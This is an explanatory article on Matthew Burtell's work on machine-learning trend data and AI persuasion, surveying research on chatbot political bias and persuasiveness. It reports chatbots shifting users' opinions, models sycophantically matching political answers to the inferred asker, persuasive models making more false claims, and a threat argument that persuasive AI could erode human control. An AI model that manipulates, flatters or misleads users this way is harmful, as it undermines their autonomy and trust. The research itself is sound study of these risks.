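# Matthew Burtell on AI-driven persuasion and trends in machine learning

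## Who is Matthew Burtell, and what did he contribute to early data on machine-learning trends?

Matthew Burtell is an American policy analyst who works on artificial intelligence at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C. Much of his relevance to AI safety comes from his writing on AI persuasion, a process by which an AI system changes its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended the change. He and Thomas Woodside, then both at Yale University, described the risks in *Artificial Influence* (2023). In March 2026, he and Yusuf Mahmood wrote a brief for AFPI on AI's influence on opinion. Burtell is also credited on an early public dataset about the growth of machine-learning systems, which was later developed into a database that the research institute Epoch AI maintains today. This work is connected to his writing on persuasion because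 researchers have since asked whether bigger models are also more persuasive.

Before working on AI, Burtell served in the US Navy, where he ran computer networks aboard the aircraft carrier USS Ronald Reagan. He then studied computer science and mathematics at Yale, graduating in 2023, and worked there as a research assistant in a laboratory for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, he next became a junior fellow there. In January 2025 TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, announced him as a Congressional Innovation Fellow, and he worked on AI and competition policy for Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. He is now the America First Policy Institute's senior policy analyst for AI and emerging technology.

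At Yale, Burtell was also one of 35 co-authors on *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on logical reasoning in language models. At CSET he co-wrote a report on AI in military decision-making and worked on AI agents, systems that pursue complicated goals with little supervision. In *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2024), he and Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, argued that without agreed tests, federal agencies could not enforce demands for "safe" AI in the systems they buy. They gave the persuasive power of chatbots as an example of something researchers had almost no way to measure.

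### How researchers measure a model

Size and training effort are easier to measure than persuasiveness, and the early trend data dealt with these.

A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* uses the phrase "Mary had a little lamb" to explain the training. Given only "Mary", the model assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The training procedure compares that prediction with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts numbers inside the model to make the right word more likely next time. It then repeats the process with "Mary had", and so on through the rest of the text. These adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has.

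Developers call the stage in which a model learns from its main body of data pre-training. A model with no further training does not reliably follow instructions, and its output can mirror the hate speech and dangerous information in its source text. Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some developers publish the figure. For the rest, researchers have to estimate it, and Epoch describes two ways of doing so in an older guide to its database. One counts operations:

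training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

Under this formula, training a model with a billion connections on one pass through 20 billion examples takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The alternative is to multiply training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved.

Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over t months, so small differences in T become large differences in growth after a few years.

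### Who made the 2021 dataset

In June 2021, Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a post with a dataset of 139 systems. In the acknowledgements, they thank an adviser, a Spanish community group and three people who discussed the work or submitted systems, but not Burtell.

Burtell's name appears eight months later, in a footnote to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) ask anyone who uses their dataset to cite it as "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning", dated 2021, and they credit it to nine people. Burtell is fourth, directly after the three who wrote the June post. He is not among the paper's six authors or in its acknowledgements. Cerón and Amogh Nanjajjar are also credited for the data but not for the paper.

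Epoch AI, which Sevilla co-founded and directs, continued to credit Burtell. On an old spreadsheet copy of *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), Epoch lists him fourth of twenty "employees and collaborators" who collected the data. It doesn't specify which he was, but his biographies at CSET, TechCongress and AFPI mention no job at Epoch.

Burtell's TechCongress biography says he co-authored research at Yale on "trends in AI development", which fits the dataset citation well. His CSET biography says he contributed to research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes predictably with its size, data and compute. That could be the same project or a related one.

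It is unclear from these credits which entries Burtell gathered or whether he ran any of the analyses. He may have joined soon after the original three, judging by the order of the names, but that is weak evidence. He can reasonably claim to have helped build the dataset, but credit for the published findings belongs to the people who signed the post and the paper.

Epoch AI has also given two accounts of the database's origin. On its current data page, it traces the database to the 2022 compute paper. In an earlier announcement, when the collection had just passed 700 notable models, it described the database as building on a model and parameter dataset "first introduced in 2021". The earlier account fits the June post and the date in the nine-name citation.

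### What the parameter counts showed

Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón built their dataset by reading hundreds of technical papers for parameter counts. They chose systems using criteria of notability that they called subjective: more than 1,000 citations, a prize such as a paper-of-the-year award, or recognition in later work as seminal. When a paper described one model at several sizes, they usually recorded the main version or the largest.

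They acknowledged that the collection was biased towards academic and English-language papers, recent systems, and systems for vision, language and games. It also favoured papers that made the parameter count easy to find, especially those by developers testing how large a model could get, and systems the three "personally found interesting or impressive". They expected to have made mistakes and offered $5 for each error found or system added, up to $600 in total.

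The bias toward record-size models tends to make any recent growth look steeper. Only 25 of the 139 systems date from before 2000, so there is little data on the older trend.

The three authors claimed "weak support" for two findings. One was that the trend in model size did not change in 2011–2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began its rise. In the fields they studied, size doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 onward, both before and after that rise began. They inferred that deep learning's rise was less a sudden change of method than the point at which a steadily improving approach overtook its rivals.

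The other finding was that the growth trend in language model size did seem to shift, somewhere between 2016 and 2018. The post twice gives the new doubling time as 4 to 8 months, including in its summary, but an "eyeball estimate" elsewhere puts it at 3 to 5 months. Over two years, doubling every 8 months makes a model 8 times larger, while doubling every 3 months makes it 256 times larger. The authors wondered whether developers had simply noticed the advantages of size, or whether new designs such as the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, had made size more useful.

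A year later, some of the same researchers repeated the analysis on 237 systems. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, found that model size had doubled about every 40 months before 2018 and about every 4 months from 2018 to 2022. The larger sample therefore also showed the acceleration. The 4-month figure is less certain, because the single trend line fitted to the data explains only 31% of the variation.

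Part of the trouble was that, from 2020, many models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but very few fell in between. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's GPT-3 had opened this gap by jumping to ten times the size of earlier systems, after which its competitors built models above the gap and everyone else stayed below it. When they fitted the two groups separately, the smaller models doubled in size every 8 months and the larger ones showed no clear growth. So even with better data, the estimated growth rate after 2018 depended on whether one fitted a single trend or two.

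### Training compute before and after 2010

Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón had already written that training compute was arguably a more important indicator of progress than model size. For the 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues collected compute figures for 123 milestone systems and fitted trend lines to them. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010, training compute doubled about every 6 months.

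Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 20 months doubles three times and becomes 8 times larger, while one that doubles every 6 months doubles ten times and becomes 1,024 times larger.

Sevilla and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 17 to 29 months for the earlier period and 4 to 9 months for the later one. Over five years, these ranges imply roughly 4-fold to 12-fold growth before deep learning and 100-fold to 33,000-fold growth after it began. The exact pace is therefore very uncertain, but the ranges are far enough apart that the speed-up itself looks secure. The evidence is weakest for the early period, where the data include only 19 systems across almost six decades.

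Compute could break from its earlier trend around 2010 while model size grew smoothly, because size is only one term in the formula for compute. Developers could also have trained on more examples, gone through them more times, or adopted designs that use each parameter more often. Still, the break weakens the broader claim that deep learning merely continued existing trends, which may hold for model size but does not hold for training compute.

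Sevilla and colleagues also proposed a separate trend for very large models, starting in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Large companies trained these models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other systems of the time, and the compute doubled more slowly, about every 10 months. The separate trend helped them explain why earlier estimates differed so much. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, using 15 systems, while Alex Lyzhov had found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Both analyses assumed a single trend and had few data points.

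But the evidence for a separate trend was weak. The researchers chose which models belonged to it by what they called an intuitive decision, then found a statistical threshold to justify the choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction, and that the apparent slowdown among the largest models might be noise.

### The trends in 2026

The database now covers more than 3,500 models, about 25 times as many as the 2021 post, according to Epoch AI's *AI Models*. Its rules for notability are more explicit than the original ones. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, has more than 1,000 citations, has over a million monthly users, is historically significant, or cost more than a million dollars to develop. Epoch considers its "confident" estimates accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. At today's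 growth rate, an error by a factor of 30 would misplace a model on the trend by about two years.

The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts that growth rate at 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or one doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year. The 2022 estimate of one doubling every six months equals 4-fold a year, the low end of that interval.

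| Training compute of | Period | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone systems (Sevilla and colleagues) | 1952–2010 | about 20 months | 8-fold |
| Milestone systems (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2010–2022 | about 6 months | about 1,000-fold |
| Very large systems (Sevilla and colleagues) | late 2015–2022 | about 10 months | 64-fold |
| Frontier language models (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | 5.2 months | about 3,000-fold |

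The 2022 paper covered language models, vision systems and game-playing systems, while the current figure covers only the leading language models. Allowing for that difference, the very fast growth in compute that the paper found has continued for another four years, but the slower growth it found among the largest systems has not. Frontier language models are the nearest successors to those systems, and their compute has doubled about twice as often as the 10-month trend implied. Noise now looks like a good explanation for the slower trend, as Sevilla and colleagues suspected.

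The findings on model size are harder to update. Villalobos and colleagues confirmed the acceleration around 2018. They also drew a single trend line from 1952 to 2018, which is consistent with the claim of no break in 2011–2012 but does not test it. Epoch's 2026 dashboard gives growth rates for compute, chips and capability but not parameters, so both findings still rest on data that end in 2022.

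## Why does Burtell think persuasive AI is a risk?

In 2023, Burtell and Woodside warned that persuasive machines could weaken people's control over their own future. In 2026, he and Mahmood warned of a more immediate risk, that a few companies could sway the political views of their chatbots' users.

### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion between people usually requires intent. Burtell and Woodside leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion because it is hard to know whether an AI system has any.

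This makes their definition easy to apply but very broad. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasive language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) see the advantage of definitions that don't attribute a mind to a machine. But they warn that such definitions can blur the difference between a chatbot that makes a random error and one that misleads people whenever its training or instructions reward it for doing so.

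Burtell and Woodside take the distinction between opinions and attitudes from *Communication and Persuasion*, a 1953 book by Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley. An opinion is the answer a person usually gives to a particular question, while an attitude is an inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. For example, a voter's view of a tax is an opinion, and reluctance to support the party behind it is an attitude. Burtell and Woodside think changes in attitude are often more dangerous because attitudes are closer to what people do.

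The other idea is a list of four factors that affect whether persuasion works:

- the communicator's trustworthiness, apparent intentions, affiliations and ability to offer incentives such as money
- the content of the message, particularly its power to stir emotion
- the audience's abilities, motives and desire to conform
- how long the effect lasts, since people can seem persuaded and then behave as before

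### Three early cases

In 2022, Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA, its language model for conversation, used discriminatory language. As he talked with it, Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient. His supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave, and he went public. Nobody at Google had set out to convince him that LaMDA was sentient, so Burtell and Woodside treat the case as unintended persuasion.

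Xiaoice is a companion chatbot, designed for a continuing social or romantic relationship with its user. Microsoft launched it in 2014, and it had reached 660 million users by 2020. Its designers aimed for long conversations, and by their own count a session averaged 23 turns, compared with 9 in text messaging between humans. These figures don't measure persuasion, but the worry is that a company could later exploit the trust built up over so many conversations. Burtell and Woodside imagine a chatbot partner that asks its user about a televised political debate and then casts doubt on one of the candidates.

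Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate in private. It predicted what the other players intended to do and tailored its messages to those predictions. It came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that one of their opponents was a machine. But winning also takes good strategy, so the result doesn't show how much the messages contributed.

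None of these cases compares an AI system with a human who is trying to persuade the same people.

### What AI would change

Burtell and Woodside expect AI to change who holds persuasive power. If companies sell persuasion as a service, a campaign may need only money. If regulators keep such services off the market, groups with their own AI experts will have the advantage, and possibly states and criminals will too. Personal data also becomes more valuable, because a system can use it to tailor its message to each person.

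This fitting, called personalisation, is expensive when humans do it. A political campaign, for example, needs volunteers to knock on doors. A chatbot could cheaply hold separate conversations with millions of voters at once, so opinion could shift faster than political institutions can respond. However, Burtell and Woodside's evidence for the power of personalisation is weak. It comes from marketing research in which 78% of customers said they were more likely to buy again from companies that personalise. Jones and Bergen point to studies that found only a limited advantage in tailoring messages to particular groups.

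Automated accounts could also mislead people about how popular an idea is. People tend to adopt the views of those around them, and governments already exploit this by enlisting people to flood social media with favourable posts. AI would make it much cheaper to fake this kind of support.

It is less clear whether AI would be a better persuader than a human, and Burtell and Woodside give reasons on both sides. An AI system can write many drafts and send the one most likely to work, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. It doesn't tire and has no reputation to lose. It can easily raise a subject as often as necessary, whereas a doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see that patient for months. It can also play a role, and users may trust a chatbot that talks like a therapist more than they should.

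But a chatbot has no body, so it lacks the gestures and mannerisms that help people decide whom to trust. It also can't speak from experience, and a restaurant review means more from someone who has eaten there. Many people distrust new technology, especially when they distrust the company or government behind it, although some may trust a machine more than a person. It is also unclear whether people feel pressure to conform when they talk to a machine in private. A fake crowd on social media might create that pressure where a single chatbot would not.

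### The argument about loss of control

The most serious claim in *Artificial Influence* is that persuasive AI could contribute to a loss of human control. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems become highly persuasive, for instance more persuasive than 99% of humans. Burtell and Woodside suppose this. They explain why it might happen but offer no measurements.
2. These systems spread without regulation until machines hold most of society's persuasive power. There is some support for the spread: AI conversation is cheap, developers were already releasing models that anyone could run, and the market punishes obvious falsehoods but not persuasion. That machines would hold most of the power is a supposition.
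3. People's beliefs come to follow what the machines promote. This is also a supposition. Lemoine's experience shows that it can happen to one person on one subject, which is far from a whole society.
4. What the machines promote depends on the few people who run them, or on incentives built into the systems, such as making customers more predictable. Here the support comes from recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on sites like YouTube. In a simulation, researchers at Berkeley found that such a system could shift its users' preferences, but it was unclear whether this happens in practice.
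5. Humans lose some control over their own future, because they act on beliefs that serve the machines' administrators or incentives. This is an inference from the other steps, and Burtell and Woodside say only that persuasive AI "could contribute" to it.

Burtell also argues that false beliefs may spread more easily in a world with persuasive AI, since a persuasive system can quickly invent an explanation for any fact that doesn't fit them.

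The argument does not depend on the 99% figure, because a system of ordinary skill could have great influence if it talked to hundreds of millions of people. But it does require the machines to push in a common direction. If different AI systems promoted different things, people's beliefs would not converge, even if machines did nearly all of the persuading.

### Would AI add much to an old industry?

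AI might also change very little, as Jones and Bergen point out. Advertisers, political campaigns and governments have long worked to refine their methods of persuasion. Burtell and Woodside report that spending on advertising worldwide exceeded $700 billion in 2021, and political spending before the 2020 US election exceeded $14 billion. AI may not improve on the best messages that humans already write. If both sides of a dispute use it, their efforts may cancel out.

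AI can change the setting of persuasion as well as the message. People usually know that an advertisement is meant to sell them something, but they come to a chatbot for help or company. The chatbot can ask them questions, remember the answers and hold back an argument until it is likely to work. Developers can also reward a model directly for changing minds, as Jones and Bergen note, and this might produce methods that no human persuader has tried.

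Rival persuaders won't always offset each other. When a chatbot shifts opinion by accident, opponents may not notice there is anything to answer. Persuasion also won't cancel out if the most popular chatbots all lean the same way, as Burtell went on to argue.

### The 2026 brief

In March 2026, Burtell and Mahmood made that argument in the America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency*. They claim that hidden design choices tilt chatbots to the left, and that companies could use AI to shape public opinion "without public consent". (The brief also covers child safety and national security.)

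Burtell and Mahmood open with the example of Google's Gemini image generator, which in February 2024 drew America's Founding Fathers as black women. Anyone could see the error, and Google apologised and replaced the model within three weeks. They argue that a slanted answer about politics is harder to catch because there is no objective benchmark to compare it with.

They describe several ways a model can acquire a slant. It can absorb one in pre-training from sources such as Wikipedia. In post-training, it can pick up the biases of the contractors who give feedback on its answers. Developers can also write a slant into the system prompt, a hidden message the model receives along with the user's.

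Burtell and Mahmood also claim that executives bias their models deliberately, although nothing described so far requires a plan to influence anyone. Their evidence is an exchange that followed the US tariff announcement of April 2025. The investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias its model towards "better policies", and Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". Altman may have been joking, and his reply doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything.

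Burtell said in Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* that "AI is persuasive, and it also leans left." He called the lean centre-left and said that, combined with AI's persuasiveness, it may influence what people believe about policy. This is plausible, since researchers at the University of Washington found that both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the political views of a deliberately biased chatbot.

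The concern has narrowed since 2023, when Burtell and Woodside feared systems that nobody fully understands or controls, and the possible effect on humanity's future. Burtell and Mahmood worry about companies that can steer their systems and about the effect on American politics, and they leave out the argument about loss of human control. The direction of the bias is also different from 2023, when one of the examples was GPT-3's reply that global warming is a hoax.

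The brief keeps two earlier ideas, that a system can influence people without anyone intending it and that a small group of administrators may gain great influence over what everyone else believes. The brief is joint work for a conservative institute, so the change of focus may not reflect a change in Burtell's own views.

### Do chatbots lean left?

The main figure in the America First Policy Institute brief is that 23 of 24 language models leaned left on 11 political orientation tests. Someone had deliberately trained the other model to lean right. The numbers match those in David Rozado's *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024). Between December 2023 and January 2024, he gave 24 chatbots each of 11 tests ten times. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.7 on economic questions and −4.2 on social ones, both left of centre.

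The study supports the general claim but not all of the details. On one of the 11 tests, the Nolan Test, most chatbots scored as centrist. Rozado trained a right-leaning model in a separate experiment, but it was not one of the 24 models in the study. He also warned against treating his results as evidence that companies deliberately give their models political preferences. He suggested that the lean could be an unintended result of the instructions given to human annotators or of prevailing cultural norms, or that it could have spread as developers trained new models on ChatGPT's output.

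The separate experiment supports Burtell and Mahmood's case more than the count does. Rozado moved GPT-3.5's politics to the right with about 32,000 pieces of text, some from conservative magazines and books, and to the left with about 34,000. Neither change took much computing power. A company could therefore change its chatbot's politics quite easily.

Some researchers have compared such tests to a "spinning arrow", because a model's answers can change with the wording and because the tests force it to choose from fixed options. Rozado replied that when he repeated a test with different wording around the questions, the results leaned in a similar direction and scores typically varied by about 8%. But he accepted that forced choices were a limitation.

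To get around it, Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) added three methods based on free-form writing. He compared the chatbots' vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, had another model classify their policy recommendations, and had it rate how favourably they wrote about 290 public figures. All three methods showed a left lean, stronger in some chatbots than others. But using a model as the judge may have exaggerated the result. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning.

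People also see a political lean in the models' answers. For the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all of the models favoured Democratic views. However, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on only 18 of the 30 questions. Rankings of individual models are less reliable. These respondents found Google's Gemini models the most neutral, whereas Rozado had ranked two Gemini models as the most biased, perhaps because the versions or the methods differed.

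The lean also appears outside the United States. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues at the University of Copenhagen (2026) tested chatbots with a candidate quiz from Denmark's 2022 election and found them all at or left of the centre. More recently, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) again placed models on the libertarian left. The models' answers hardly changed when the researchers told them to respond as centrists.

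Chatbots' politics have become more varied, though. In late 2025, researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* The mainstream ones generally still leaned left when they answered, but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused. Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question. Elon Musk's Grok had moved right on the Political Compass but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew Research Center's quiz.

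Brookings also describes Musk changing the answers of his chatbot, Grok. In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, he released a version that named low fertility rates instead. This is better evidence than the Altman exchange that companies can steer their chatbots, although Musk steered his to the right and did it in public.

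OpenAI reports much less bias in its own test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*, the company used 500 prompts and also found bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses. But the test measures particular faults, such as dismissing the user's viewpoint or presenting a political opinion as the model's own, so it isn't directly comparable with the quizzes. Brookings objects that OpenAI gave outsiders too little detail to reproduce the test.

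A deeper problem with all single scores is that a chatbot's political answers can depend on who is asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel found in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). They gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans and varied only what the asker said about themselves.

| What the asker said | Share of answers closer to Democrats' views |
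|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The models also seemed to treat the tester as left-leaning. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to guess which answer the asker wanted to hear, without saying anything about that person, the models picked the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time.

If chatbots give conservatives conservative answers, they may confirm what each user already thinks more than they pull the whole population left. Users who never reveal their politics would still get the default lean, and few people state their politics to a chatbot as bluntly as the researchers did. But a chatbot that learns about its users over many conversations may be able to infer their politics. Burtell and Woodside feared personalisation as a tool of persuasion, but in that case it would work against their argument about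 loss of control, which requires chatbots to push people in a common direction.

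## What have experiments since 2023 shown about AI's power to persuade?

Large randomised experiments since Burtell and Woodside wrote in 2023 show that a chatbot told to persuade can change people's opinions within minutes, and that by 2026 the best chatbots did this better than skilled humans in text conversations. Their advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can produce, with little help from personal data. However, most of the effect fades within months.

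### How far can one conversation move an opinion?

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in *Science*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to test 19 language models. In each conversation, a model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

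Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. If the control group's final average is 50 and the other group's is 60, the effect is 10 points. This could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a fifth of them moved 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

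The average effect was 9.4 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions raised it to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

A conversation with a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear benefit from interaction, but their study was much smaller.

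### Are bigger models more persuasive?

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. Training compute is currently growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. If the relationship held, that growth alone would add roughly one point a year. The compute figures for closed models such as GPT-4o are based on Epoch AI's estimates.

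This trend may not hold for commercial models. It was clear among open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had post-trained in the same way, but among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points and could easily have been zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which probably took 5 to 12 times as much compute to train. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger difference than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute.

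Progress in AI can still affect how persuasive models are. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment on nine controversial topics in which models with stronger general abilities persuaded more people, while weaker ones often hardened the views they were meant to change. But general ability depends on post-training as well as size.

### Training a model to persuade

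The 2025 experiments tested Burtell and Woodside's idea that an AI system could write many replies and send the best one. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the second model chose one to send.

This added 2.3 points to the open models' persuasive effect. It raised a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group without a large budget could build a highly persuasive model. Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter much.

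Training a model to imitate successful conversations, a simpler method, has had mixed results. It made no clear difference in the 2025 experiments. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), it increased opinion change by 0.3 standard deviations, although the researchers had not registered their plan in advance.

A model's instructions also affect how persuasive it is. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, was less effective than the plain instruction.

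Newer models don't all respond in the same way. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same facts-and-evidence prompt in two experiments with 19,145 people. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 points to 11. (These points are changes in the share of people who supported a policy, not in an average rating.)

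### Does personal data help?

Burtell and Woodside thought personalisation at scale could be "a dramatic force multiplier". The 2025 experiments tested personalisation in three ways. Some chatbots received the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it. Others were trained on conversations that included details such as age and political party. In a third version, the model that chose between replies could use those details.

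Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues also found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Some evidence points the other way. In Matz, Teeny and colleagues' *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to give slightly more money to politicians who used matching messages. But people's ratings of a message are a poor predictor of whether it changes their minds.

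A chatbot with no personal data can still respond to what the user types, so these experiments measure the effect of adding personal data, not the effect of responding to the user. They also don't test the other half of the 2023 argument, that AI makes millions of separate conversations cheap. But Burtell and Woodside expected knowing about the individual to make persuasion much stronger, and so far it has made little difference.

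### Many facts, some of them false

The number of factual claims a chatbot made was the best predictor of persuasion in the 2025 experiments. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check all 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But claims tended to be less accurate when the AI was more persuasive. With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 GPT-4o dropped from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conversations overall, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

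The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many claims also makes more mistakes.

Users don't appear to notice false claims. In a later study, described below, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who heard more of them were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. This fits Burtell and Woodside's warning that the market discourages obvious falsehoods but not plausible ones.

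### AI against human persuaders

Early results gave little evidence that AI was more persuasive than humans. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, covered 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and humans had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI was slightly worse at changing people's intentions.

By 2025, two studies suggested that AI could match or beat ordinary online workers at persuasion. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) tested GPT-4 in debates, and Schoenegger and colleagues compared AI with humans who could earn a bonus.

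The results of comparisons with political advertising also changed quickly. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on 10,417 people and found the chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the 2026 follow-up, newer chatbots raised support for a pro-immigration policy by 20 points, compared with 14 for a video advertisement.

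Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They arranged 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

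| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

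The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The number of claims also predicted how persuasive the humans were. This finding bears on a question Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington raised in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* about why facts should make chatbots more persuasive but not people.

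These results give some support to the first step in Burtell and Woodside's argument about loss of control, where they imagined AI more persuasive than 99% of humans. None of the 275 online workers and debaters was more persuasive than the AI's average. From the spread of these people's results, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a less than 0.1% chance that a new persuader from any of these groups would beat that average.

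But this applies to short text conversations between strangers. The humans could not paste in prepared answers, and politicians or experienced salespeople might do better. A friend or doctor might also have an advantage over a stranger.

### Votes, signatures and donations

Views on a policy may be easier to change than a vote. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this around national elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025). More than 2,300 Americans talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

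David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the conversations in the United States moved people by a couple of points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. That effect is small, but larger than a campaign advertisement usually has. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. Nature Asia (2025) noted that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

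Other experiments have measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 people in the UK to support real petitions. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

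The chatbots that changed opinions most were different from those that gained the most petition signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

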